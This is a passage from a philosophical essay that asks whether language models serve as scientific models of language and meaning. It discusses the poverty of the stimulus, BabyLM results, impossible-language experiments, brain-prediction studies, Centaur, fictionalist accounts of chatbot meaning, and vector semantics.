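In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) use this distinction to analyse a dispute between three camps. Insulationists, such as Chomsky, consider language models irrelevant to linguistics because the models need far more words than a child hears and predict without explaining. Eliminativists, such as Piantadosi, think the models can replace traditional theories. Conciliationists, including Millière, Futrell and Mahowald, use them to test and refine theories. According to Suzuki and Sugawara, insulationists dismiss how-possibly explanations for not being how-actually ones, while eliminativists mistake how-possibly explanations for how-actually ones. Conciliationists are closer to the truth but often leave it unclear what linguists can learn from an experiment on a network.

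Suzuki and Sugawara's answer draws on the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff's work on what he called minimal models in economics. A minimal model need not resemble anything real. People learn from it when it presents a credible case of Y without X, which gives them a reason to doubt that Y requires X. Linguists often make claims of this form, for example that children could not acquire grammar without innate constraints. A network that acquires the grammar without those constraints is a counterexample, even if it works nothing like a brain. But the case has to be credible to people who know the subject. A network that needed a thousand lifetimes of text would be weak evidence of what is possible for a child.

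For a how-actually explanation, Suzuki and Sugawara adopt two requirements from Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins. The first is that the model take the same kind of input as people, perform the relevant task and broadly predict how people behave, including their mistakes. The second, called transform similarity, is that researchers be able to map the model's internal activity onto a brain's activity with the same sort of mapping, such as a linear one, that they would use between two people's brains. Networks that recognise objects in photographs do well on both. They make errors similar to those of people and other primates, and their lower, middle and higher layers best predict activity at successive stages of the visual system. Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that language models do not yet meet either requirement.

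They also place the two kinds of explanation at opposite ends of a continuum, which seems less convincing. Training a network on only as many words as a child hears makes what it shows to be possible more relevant to children. But we would need separate evidence to show that the network and the child learn by the same mechanism.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus is the most famous claim of impossibility in linguistics. The sentences a child hears are compatible with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same complex rules as the people around them. Chomsky concluded that children must be born with constraints specific to language, which he called universal grammar.

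The usual example is how English speakers form questions. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?", which fits at least two rules: move the first "is" to the front, or move the "is" of the main clause to the front. The rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry", which the first rule turns into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Chomsky's supporters say that children don't make this mistake, although they seldom hear a sentence that would show them the first rule is wrong.

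People often support this argument with a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. In Gold's set-up, a learner hears the sentences of a language one at a time and guesses a grammar after each. Every sentence appears eventually, in any order and possibly more than once, but nobody tells the learner that something is not a sentence. The learner succeeds if it eventually reaches a correct grammar and never changes its guess again. Gold proved that no single learner can do this for every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

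An example with one word shows why. Suppose the only word is "a", and the possible languages are all the finite sets of strings such as "a", "aa" and "aaa", plus the infinite language that contains every such string. A speaker repeats "a" until the learner guesses the language whose only sentence is "a", which the learner must eventually do if it can learn that language. The speaker then adds "aa" and repeats both sentences until the learner guesses the language with just those two, then adds "aaa", and so on. If this continues forever, the speaker produces every sentence of the infinite language, but the learner never settles on it.

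So a learner who gets only examples needs some restriction, either on the languages it considers or on the examples. The theorem does not show that the restriction must be innate or specific to language. Gold suggested that possible human languages might form a smaller class, that children might receive corrections nobody had recognised, or that the examples might not come in an arbitrary order. His learner must also get the grammar exactly right, even when the speaker is trying to mislead it. If speakers choose sentences at random, the absence of a sentence becomes evidence that it isn't in the language. Suppose that half of what people say in the infinite language is longer than "a". The chance of hearing "a" twenty times in a row is then about one in a million, so a learner who hears this can reasonably conclude that its language has no longer sentences. In 1969 James Horning proved that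 a learner can identify certain probabilistic grammars from random samples.

Training a language model resembles this second situation more than Gold's, because the loss rewards good estimates of probability. So Gold's theorem doesn't rule out a network learning English from examples. Chomsky's argument is about how little language a child hears, and researchers can test whether a network can learn from the same amount.

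### Child-sized training data

Since 2023, researchers have organised such tests in an annual competition, the BabyLM Challenge. Entrants train a network on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites an estimate that children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five, when their grammar is close to an adult's. Early entrants could train on the same text as many times as they liked. The rules described in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) limit training to 100 million words in the smaller track and a billion in the larger, including repetitions.

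The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In Bazin and colleagues' review, the best network was GPT-BERT, which learns both by filling gaps and by predicting the next word. It scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score roughly 90 per cent.

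Progress since then has been slow. GPT-BERT won in 2024, and the organisers used it as a baseline in 2025. The 2025 winner for language tasks in the larger track averaged 58.4 on them, below the 63.0 averaged by the best version of GPT-BERT. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the new leaderboard on 6 May 2026 was 80.75 per cent, from a network trained on about 100 million words. Adding pictures has not helped so far. The organisers report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) that no entry in the track for images and text had beaten their baselines, and they merged that track into the others.

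How close this is to human learning depends on the test. Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, and Suzuki and Sugawara take such results as a sign that a human amount of data can be enough for robust learning. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports signs that networks trained on this much text learn particular grammatical constructions. But BLiMP mostly covers constructions common in any large text, whereas the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about rare ones. A GPT-2 network trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a test of rare constructions. Such networks did little better than chance on forming questions, and five times as much text did not help. In another experiment, networks trained only on transcripts of conversations with children failed to follow the rule that moves the "is" of the main clause.

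Bazin and colleagues seem right to conclude that the BabyLM results don't refute Chomsky's argument. They also think that networks and children learn differently, partly because GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP whether its 4.3 million training words came from those transcripts or from Wikipedia. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the source of the words may also matter less to children than one would expect. As they mention, children of the Tsimane, a people in Bolivia, hear very little speech addressed to them.

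If a network mastered these constructions from the amount of text a child encounters, its success would refute the claim that no learner could do so without innate constraints specific to language. It would not show that children lack such constraints, just as a pocket calculator can multiply without a brain but its workings don't explain how people multiply. A network's failure would be less informative than its success, because a better design might succeed. The comparison with children is also unfair in both directions, since networks may read their text ten times, while children can see what people are talking about and get responses to what they say.

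### Impossible languages

Insulationists also object that language models can learn too much. Linguists call a language impossible if no child could acquire it. A standard example is a language that negates a sentence by inserting a word after the third word, whatever the sentence's structure. In *Large languages, impossible languages and human brains*, Moro, Greco and Cappa (2023) argue that language models lack this limit on what they can learn, which makes them unsuitable as models of the human language faculty. In a *New York Times* article the same year, Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that such programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility".

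In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this by training the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on altered versions of the BabyLM text. In some versions, they shuffled each sentence, either at random or in a fixed way that depended on its length. In others, they reversed all or part of every sentence. In a third group, they removed the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural and put a marker four words later, so that "She waters the plants in the garden" became "She water the plants in the S garden". In the control version, the marker came straight after the verb.

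Kallini and colleagues measured each network's perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the network is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Random shuffling produced the highest perplexity, followed by shuffling that depended on length. The controls, which were ordinary English or close to it, generally produced the lowest, but reversing the sentences or moving the marker made little difference. The network gave the markers a higher probability when they directly followed the verb. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 favours languages in which words that help to predict each other are close together, as they tend to be in human languages.

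Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. Randomly shuffled sentences have no word order to learn, and shuffling by length creates a separate language for every sentence length, which would be harder for any learner. GPT-2 learned several of the other languages almost as easily as English. Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, criticises the choice of control, because putting a marker straight after the verb is also a rule about position, with a distance of zero instead of four. To test whether networks prefer rules about grammatical structure, researchers need a control whose rule refers to phrases, such as putting the marker after the verb's whole object.

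Attempts to extend the experiment to other languages have produced conflicting results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences in 12 languages. In 11 of them, the real language had a lower perplexity than any of its altered versions throughout training. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But the network didn't separate possible languages from impossible ones overall, since English shuffled in groups of three tokens was easier for it than ordinary Russian, Turkish or Arabic.

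Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared how easily GPT-2 learned nine languages and six altered versions of each. The real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder to learn, but reversing every sentence made seven of them easier. Ziv and colleagues divided the text into tokens differently from the earlier studies and used other training settings, which they admit could have affected the results. They reply, fairly, that if ease of learning explained which languages exist, it should not depend on such details.

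*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models handle most of the altered languages better than smaller models do. The table shows the percentage by which each alteration raised perplexity relative to the unaltered text.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled according to length | 58.3 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
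| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Shuffled at random | 83.9 | 33.6 | 39.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from switching from GPT-2 to Qwen, which differ in much more than size. Jia and colleagues also fine-tuned the larger models, which had already been trained on English and only had to learn how the altered text differs from it. A child learning a first language has no earlier language to build on.

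The evidence about people is also thin. *Language Re-generation* (2026) points out that a much-cited 1993 study of how people learn impossible languages tested one person. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald's reply to critics, adds that adults in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Moro's side emphasises that the real and impossible versions engaged different brain regions. Adults may also solve impossible rules as puzzles, in which case their performance would be weak evidence about how children learn.

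Futrell and Mahowald think a general learner can still find some languages easier than others. *One model for the learning of language* supports this view with a program that can in principle learn any pattern a computer can generate, but in practice had trouble with the language of all strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. Researchers can also strengthen a network's preference for some languages over others. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way of preparing a network, before it sees any English, that made altered languages relatively harder for it to learn.

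Together, these studies show that GPT-2 has some preference for word orders with short-range patterns, but not that it shares children's limits. This counts against language models as how-actually explanations of learning, but not as how-possibly explanations. If networks have no preference for human languages, as Bowers and Mitchell believe, then any English grammar they learn from a child's amount of text can be learned without such a preference. But we could not use such a network to explain why human languages have so much in common.

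### Predicting brain responses

Some researchers test whether networks process language as people do by comparing them with recordings of brain activity. People read sentences in a scanner, and a network processes the same sentences. For each location in the brain, the researchers fit a linear formula that predicts the response from the network's vectors. They then measure how well the predictions correlate with the recordings for sentences not used in the fitting. Because recordings are noisy, the researchers divide this correlation by an estimate of the highest correlation any model could achieve. For example, with invented figures, a correlation of 0.24 and an estimated maximum of 0.32 give a score of 0.75.

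In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared many language models in this way and found that transformers predicted a substantial share of the brain activity that any model could predict. Transformers with random weights also did fairly well. This may mean that the transformer's design already captures something about how the brain handles language, or that a model can score well for trivial reasons. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same brain scans in 2024 and found that simple variables, such as the length of a sentence and the position of a word in it, could account for much of the success, and that information about syntax added little. Even an untrained transformer encodes the position of each word, which could explain why it did well.

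A high score therefore leaves considerable link uncertainty, since it doesn't show which properties of the network match the brain. Suzuki and Sugawara add that researchers understand the stages of visual processing well enough to check whether a network's layers correspond to them in the right order, but have no comparable map for language. A survey of language neuroscientists found that they did not agree on where Broca's and Wernicke's areas are. Until there is such a map, nobody can say what a successful match between a language model and the brain would look like.

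### Centaur and simulated participants

Other researchers compare the behaviour of networks with that of people. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Given a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models did in almost every experiment, and it also predicted choices well after some changes to the tasks. Binz and colleagues presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

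*Not Even Wrong* (2025) replies that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. Centaur contains no mechanism for how people decide, and the same method could fit data that have nothing to do with minds. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accuses Centaur's supporters of assuming functionalism without defending it. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whatever the system is made of. But matching people's answers would not satisfy most functionalists either, because they also care about how internal states interact.

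A system can predict people's choices correctly without explaining how they make them. Suppose people can have 40 dollars for certain or a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars, and they take the gamble. They may have worked out that it is worth 50 dollars on average, or they may simply be attracted to the larger prize. If the chance falls to 30 per cent, the gamble is worth only 30 dollars on average, so people who calculate should switch to the certain 40 dollars and people who go for the larger prize should not. Centaur might predict this too, if its training data contained similar choices, but somebody would still have to propose the two explanations and test which one fits. Dupre made a similar point about linguistic competence, because different rules can produce the same sentences.

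Imitating participants therefore doesn't make Centaur a scientific representation of their minds. In terms of Weisberg's construal, its predictions stand for people's choices and meet a demanding standard of accuracy, but nobody has assigned its internal parts to memory, attention or anything else that produces those choices. It can still help psychologists build a model that does represent these things. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simpler model of decision-making missed. These choices revealed regularities in people's behaviour that the simpler model had not captured, so they revised it. The explanation is in the revised model, which a psychologist can read.

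Some researchers use language models in place of human participants. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 descriptions of real respondents to American surveys and found that its answers reproduced many of the patterns in the respondents' answers. This could be a cheap way to try out a questionnaire, but such a comparison supports the method only for questions similar to those that researchers have checked. For a question unlike those, they can check the simulation only by surveying people, which makes the simulation unnecessary.

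### Model organisms

In 1991 the psychologist Michael McCloskey proposed treating neural networks as something like animal models. Biologists use fruit flies as a simpler system for experiments that would be impossible or wrong to do on people, without regarding the fly as a theory of heredity or a copy of a human being. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, make a similar case for language models. Raising children on an impossible language would be unethical, and adults who learn an artificial language in a laboratory already speak a real one. But researchers can decide everything a network reads, then train it again with a single change.

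In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald studied how networks learn phrases like "a beautiful five days", which is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They removed every phrase of this kind from a text of about 100 million words and trained networks on the rest. The networks still preferred the phrase to scrambled versions such as "beautiful a five days". When Misra and Mahowald also removed related phrases, such as "a few days", the networks did worse. This is a good how-possibly explanation because it shows that a learner can acquire a rare construction from more common ones without encountering it.

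Applying the result to children is harder than applying results from flies to people, because a network and a child have no common ancestor and share only some of the language they learn from. This partly justifies Resnik's doubts about calling language models "model systems". But the experiment gives psychologists a specific hypothesis to test. If children learn the construction in the same way, those who hear "a few days" and similar phrases more often should accept "a beautiful five days" at a younger age, even if they have never heard anyone say it.

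## If a language model is a model of language, does it represent meaning?

People who say that a language model represents meaning may be making any of three claims. The first is that researchers can use the model to represent facts about meaning, such as the fact that "cat" is closer in meaning to "dog" than to "invoice". The second is that the network's internal states have semantic content, so that some pattern of activity is about cats whether or not a researcher interprets it that way. The third is that the model's outputs mean something, so that a chatbot's sentence "Your train leaves at nine" is about a train.

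### From a model of language to meaning

The inference to the claim about researchers goes like this:

1. The network is a scientific model of English.
2. English words and sentences have meanings.
3. So researchers can use the network to represent facts about those meanings.

The fact that a language model is a model of language does not by itself imply that it represents meaning, because a model need not cover every aspect of its target. Newton's model of Mercury, for example, doesn't represent the planet's magnetic field. The inference also requires researchers to have a construal whose scope includes meaning and which assigns some part of the network to it. A construal that covers only subject-verb agreement would not be enough. With a suitable construal, the network does represent meaning, although it may do so badly.

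To infer that the network's internal states have content, we would need to assume that whatever stands for something to its users is also about that thing in its own right. A paper map is a counterexample. It stands for a city to a reader who knows how maps work, but it isn't about the city in its own right, because nothing in the map interprets the blue line as a river.

A model can share some properties with its target and lack others. Frisch's model of the business cycle, for example, produced slumps without putting anyone out of work. So we cannot infer that a language model's outputs are meaningful just because it models language. Language is a harder case, though, because a language model's outputs consist of the same words that people use. Whether generated sentences share the meaning of human ones depends on what gives sentences their meaning.

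The claim that a language model's internal states represent something is also independent of the claim that its outputs mean something. Mallory (2023) points out in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that we can think a parrot's brain contains representations without thinking that its speech means anything. Conversely, "Insert coins" on the screen of a parking machine means something to drivers, even if no state of the machine is about coins. Both claims may be true of language models, but the arguments for them have to come from theories of content, not from the premise that the network is a scientific model.

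### What fixes a model's target

Ruyant sorts philosophers' accounts of representation into three groups, according to whether content, users' intentions or norms determine what a model represents. One of his test cases is someone who uses a map of Lisbon to find their way around Brussels.

On content views, a model represents what it resembles in the relevant respects. A map that matches the streets of Lisbon represents Lisbon, even if its owner tries to use it in Brussels. That seems right, but resemblance is not enough for representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) discusses Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn him. Most defenders of content views therefore add that someone must use the resemblance. Resemblance doesn't seem necessary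 either, since a map of Lisbon with half the streets in the wrong place is still a map of Lisbon.

On intention views, a model represents whatever its user takes it to represent. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen argued in 2006 that even a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does. This allows for inaccurate maps, but it also implies that the map in Brussels represents Brussels, though very badly, and that nobody could ever use a map of the wrong city.

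On norm views, a model represents whatever it should be used to represent, according to its makers, an institution or established practice. The map represents Lisbon because it is meant for Lisbon, and anyone who uses it to navigate Brussels is misusing it. Lotka and Volterra's equations represent predators and prey because scientists accept using them that way. Ruyant prefers norm views because they allow for both inaccuracy and misuse.

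A user's intentions still affect what something represents on a particular occasion. Ruyant (2024), in *Two senses of representation in science*, imagines someone who navigates New York with a map of Mexico City and reaches their destination by luck. The map represents New York for that person, because they use it to form beliefs about New York and accept it as reliable, but in general it represents Mexico City, because the community considers it appropriate to use the map for that city. He bases this on Paul Grice's distinction between what a speaker means and what an expression means. Someone who calls a butterfly a moth means the butterfly, but the word "moth" keeps its usual meaning. Ruyant admits that his theory doesn't explain what makes a use appropriate.

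### Ruyant's argument

If content determined the target, a language model would represent whatever shares its structure. Some of that structure, such as the number of layers, is there to improve performance and corresponds to nothing in a language. Ruyant grants that parts of a network may match English grammar, and cites the research on BERT as evidence. But people who use a chatbot rely on a mixture of grammar, facts, anecdotes and the habits of a helpful assistant, and he doubts that this mixture resembles any particular thing in the world.

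In one of the two versions of the intention view, users suppose that the model resembles its target in respects they can specify. Users of the US Army Corps of Engineers' Bay Model, a scale model of San Francisco Bay with real water, can say that the flow in the model should resemble the flow in the bay, even if they don't know the exact laws of fluid mechanics. Users of a language model can't say which of its billions of parameters should resemble which features of the target.

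In the other version, users interpret parts of the model as standing for things. They can do this with a language model by interpreting only its input and output tokens. Suppose the input is "Venus is a" and the output is "planet". The output might stand for a kind of astronomical object, in which case the model represents the world. Or it might stand for the English word "planet", in which case the model represents text, which may in turn represent the world.

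Ruyant gives three reasons for thinking that the output stands for the word:

- Many tokens are only pieces of words, and a piece of a word doesn't stand for a piece of the thing that the word names.
- Developers train the model on texts. If they had trained it on data about molecules, it would be natural to say that it represents molecules.
- The makers call it a model of language, not a model of the world.

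He concludes that treating the outputs as statements about the world is a misuse, like using a map of Lisbon in Brussels. If users' intentions determined the model's target, people who treat the outputs this way could not be misusing it, so he also rejects intention views.

That leaves norms. Developers establish some norms when they choose the training texts, and more specific ones when they fine-tune the model to be a helpful assistant. According to Ruyant, the model represents the class of texts that are appropriate by these norms. A user then applies it to a particular text in that class. This text is nearly always imaginary, since someone who wants to know how an existing text continues can simply read it.

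Chatting is therefore a kind of fiction. The user imagines a conversation with an assistant and uses the network to find out how it would go. If the assistant writes that Venus is a planet, the network has supplied a word that fits the imagined conversation, and the user's imagination connects the word with the planet. Ruyant doesn't regard false statements as a defect, because he thinks tracking the truth isn't one of the model's functions. He also allows that these fictions can become real, as an imagined bridge does when engineers build it. A generated application letter becomes an actual letter when an applicant sends it.

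Mallory reached the same conclusion with a different argument. He argues that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless according to the main theories of meaning, but that it is implausible that everyone who responds to them is deluded. His best-known example is ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist with simple rules. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him write it for months, yet asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum thought such reactions were delusional. Mallory replies that someone who really believed she had met a new kind of intelligent being might have worried about switching it off at night. He compares the secretary to a theatregoer who cries at a character's death and may not want a colleague watching.

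Mallory emphasises that people can learn about the world through make-believe. If we hear that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is. People also treat a pocket calculator as if it were answering questions, and they learn from it because it reliably displays the correct result. They can pretend that a Ouija board answers questions too, but its answers are not reliably correct.

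The two fictionalists differ in how much they claim about meaning. Ruyant notes that some philosophers believe texts have meaning in themselves, and that a model of texts might represent such texts. His account of what the model represents therefore doesn't imply that its outputs are meaningless. Mallory concludes that they are meaningless on the basis of theories of meaning.

### Images, tools and checked outcomes

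Ruyant discusses models that complete text and sets aside those that also process images and speech. His reasons are weaker for many of the systems people use in 2026.

Ruyant's argument from tokens is doubtful even for text. The written word "planet" stands for planets even though the letter "p" stands for no part of a planet. Ruyant could reply that the written word refers only because writers use it to refer, and that a language model is not a writer. This may be true, but it is a different argument, which doesn't depend on the size of the tokens. With images, the parts of the input do correspond to parts of the object. A system that accepts pictures typically converts each small square of a photograph into a vector, and a square cut from a photograph of Venus shows part of Venus.

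Systems trained on photographs also raise a problem for the argument from training data. Ruyant says that image generators are models of images and don't represent the world in images, and he could say the same of these systems. But this is hard to reconcile with his example of the molecules. Photographs are records made with instruments, as data about molecules usually are. If training on molecular data can produce a model of molecules, it is unclear why training on photographs could not produce a model of chairs or planets.

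A network can learn about things that do not appear directly in its training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a GPT-like network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and changing that representation affected its behaviour. Ruyant accepts that such information can emerge, but he thinks it matters only on content views. He says that developers who wanted a model of the world would have trained one on data about the world.

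Some developers now do something close to that when they reward a model for answers that a computer has checked. Ruyant has a good reply, which is that the makers have simply decided that an appropriate solution must be correct. Their purposes define his class of appropriate texts, and he already includes facts among the constraints on it. But he must then concede that if nearly all the appropriate answers to a question are true, someone who learns what an appropriate answer would be also learns something about the world, just as an accurate model of a thermometer's readings is a guide to the temperature. He must also concede that a false answer is a defect by the makers' own standard.

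Tool use is a problem for the idea that users supply the reference. Suppose a system generates a command to delete a file called report.txt, and a program runs it, deleting the file. The operating system connects the name with the file, so nobody has to imagine the connection. Ruyant can reply that an output can have an effect without representing anything, since a program that produced random characters might delete the same file by accident. He could also say that the people who set up the system adopted its outputs in advance, as a company does with its automatic emails. That is plausible for a single email, but less so for Mythos 5's week of genomics research, since its users could hardly have imagined each step.

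The argument from the name "language model" is the weakest. Companies also call their systems assistants and agents. Ruyant thinks vendors encourage misuse when they invite people to treat chatbots as agents, so he needs a reason other than the makers' choice of words to accept "language model" and reject "agent". His theory also allows established practice to create norms. Many people ask chatbots about illnesses and train times and act on the answers, and developers try to make those answers accurate. Ruyant believes that people converse with chatbots only playfully or for practical purposes, without taking the conversation seriously. If he is wrong, a norm view may imply that some current systems do represent the world.

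His account therefore fits a base model that continues a story better than it fits a system that looks up a timetable before answering. In both cases, linguists can still have their own norms, whatever the makers' norms are. His 2024 definition makes representation in the general sense relative to a community, so a network could represent appropriate texts for the company that sells it and word meanings for linguists, if linguists accept this use as appropriate. Mallory similarly thinks that a historical linguist may use word vectors to represent meanings, while someone else uses the same vectors to represent patterns in a collection of texts.

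### Vector spaces as models of word meaning

Linguists who use a network's vectors as a model of word meaning have to decide which features of the vectors represent which features of meaning. They usually take a smaller angle between two vectors to represent a greater similarity in meaning. The individual numbers are then surplus structure. In the toy example with "cat" at (4, 1) and "dog" at (3, 2), swapping the two entries of every vector gives (1, 4) and (2, 3), but the cosine of the angle between them is still 0.94.

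Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes how researchers compare vector spaces. They treat two spaces as agreeing about a word to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if the spaces have different numbers of dimensions. He thinks this practice suggests a form of holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to many other words.

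Researchers could also assign meanings to directions in the space. To find these directions, they train a second network, called a sparse auto-encoder, to reproduce the activity of one layer of a language model. The auto-encoder has a very wide middle layer, and training penalises the use of more than a few of its units at once. As a result, each unit often responds to something recognisable. In one version of Claude, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they pushed the model strongly in that direction, it talked only about the bridge. On this approach, "king" might be a combination of features such as masculine and royal. Grindrod regards this as a serious challenge to holism but argues that it does not refute holism.

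A vector space of words leaves out much of meaning. In truth-conditional semantics, the meaning of "dog" includes what the word applies to, such as the set of all dogs, and the meaning of a sentence includes the conditions under which it is true. A vector space relates words to other words, but not to the things they apply to. It also leaves out speakers' purposes. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may be asking for the window to be closed, but that wish is not a property of the word "cold".

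In *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, Westera and Boleda (2019) argue that omitting reference and truth is not a defect in distributional semantics. They distinguish what an expression means from what a speaker means by it in a particular context, and they count reference, truth conditions and entailment as part of speaker meaning. They summarise this view as "words do not refer, speakers do". In Weisberg's terms, they restrict the model's scope to expression meaning, which makes these omissions harmless abstractions.

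This works well for a phrase like "the dog", which different speakers use for different dogs. It is less convincing for entailment. If something is a dog, it is an animal, whoever is speaking, and this looks like a fact about the two words. Closeness alone cannot represent this fact, because the cosine between "dog" and "animal" is the same in both directions, but not every animal is a dog. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" are also a problem. They exclude each other, but they occur in similar contexts, so their vectors tend to be close together.

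More narrowly, researchers can test how well closeness between vectors matches people's judgements. Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020) did this for words with several senses in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*. Some such words are homonyms, whose senses are unrelated, such as "bat" the animal and "bat" the piece of sports equipment, and others are polysemous, with related senses, such as "chicken" the animal and "chicken" the meat. The researchers had 105 students arrange the senses of English words on a screen, placing related senses close together. Each student saw 14 of the 32 words. For each sense, the researchers then averaged BERT's vectors from sentences that used the word in that sense, and calculated the distances between the averages.

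They compared the two sets of distances by rank correlation, which is 1 if the pairs of senses are in the same order in both sets and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. If the order of three pairs is 1, 2, 3 for the students and 1, 3, 2 for BERT, the rank correlation is 0.5. The measured correlation was 0.565, compared with 0.062 for randomly generated arrangements. Homonymous senses were also further apart than polysemous ones on the students' screens and in BERT's vectors.

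The match was much weaker, at 0.345, for words whose uses are spread more evenly over their senses, and 32 words is a small sample. Nair and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify a word's sense from its vector. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifiers scored 0.992 for homonymous pairs but only 0.752 for polysemous ones. The lower score may reflect a fault in the vectors or in the dictionary-style list of senses the researchers used. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (2020) argues that a good model should capture variation in meaning without a fixed list, and quotes the lexicographer Sue Atkins, who said "I don't believe in word senses". The word "school", for example, can refer to a building or an institution, and in "The school closed in 1990" it could refer to both.

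Results also depend on which layer the vectors come from. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared ambiguous words in different contexts in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. A word's vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved partly back together in the late ones. But next-word predictions differed most in the final layers, and swapping late-layer vectors between contexts changed the predictions. A linguist who measured only how close the vectors were in the late layers would therefore underestimate how well a model distinguishes the senses.

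Some of the test sentences make this evidence weaker than it seems. These models compute a token's vector without using later words, so the vector for "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy" cannot reflect the word "river". If it differs from the vector for "bank" in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", the difference comes from the words before "bank", which give little indication of its meaning. Other pairs, such as "The grizzly bear" and "She couldn't bear", avoid this problem because the words before "bear" indicate its meaning.

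In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as fruit and furniture, from classic psychology experiments and used an algorithm to group the items by their vectors in more than 40 language models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories, the models averaged about 0.45 with vectors for isolated words and about 0.55 at their best layers. The older Word2Vec did about as well. A version of BERT with 340 million parameters scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size, so linguists gain little from using a larger model for this purpose.

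The vectors were much worse at capturing typicality. People rate an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash, but for most models the correlation between closeness and these ratings was below 0.2. Shani and colleagues think this is because language models compress information more aggressively than people do. The findings of Scott and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the networks contain more information about typicality than closeness reveals.

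There is some evidence that word vectors contain information that a simple measure of closeness would miss. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained a mapping from word vectors to people's ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses and to bodily action. They then asked 281 people which of several invented words evoked particular sensations or movements. The answers correlated significantly with the mapping's predictions for 6 of the 11 kinds of experience tested. Researchers can therefore use vectors to represent some facts about how words relate to perception, even if the network that produced them has never perceived anything.

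All these studies concern single words. In *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, Storer and Zimmerman (2026) aim to use vectors to study how the meaning of a whole utterance develops. They gave RoBERTa a sentence one word at a time and recorded how the vector of a chosen token changed at each step. If the vector is (2, 1) after four words and (2, 4) after five, the change is (0, 3). In sentences that mislead readers at first, like the one about the hiker and the dog, the changes showed a disruption around the word where readers have to reinterpret the sentence. A classifier distinguished these sentences from unambiguous versions almost perfectly using the sequence of changes, but it did badly when the researchers shuffled the steps.

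The unambiguous versions must differ from the misleading ones in wording or punctuation, so the classifier may have relied partly on those differences. A large change in a vector shows that the new word affected the network, but not which interpretation the network had before or after. To use the sequence as a model of how readers arrive at a meaning, Storer and Zimmerman would need a construal specifying which changes stand for which interpretations, and evidence that readers change their interpretations at the same points.

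## Can a language model's states and words have meaning of their own?

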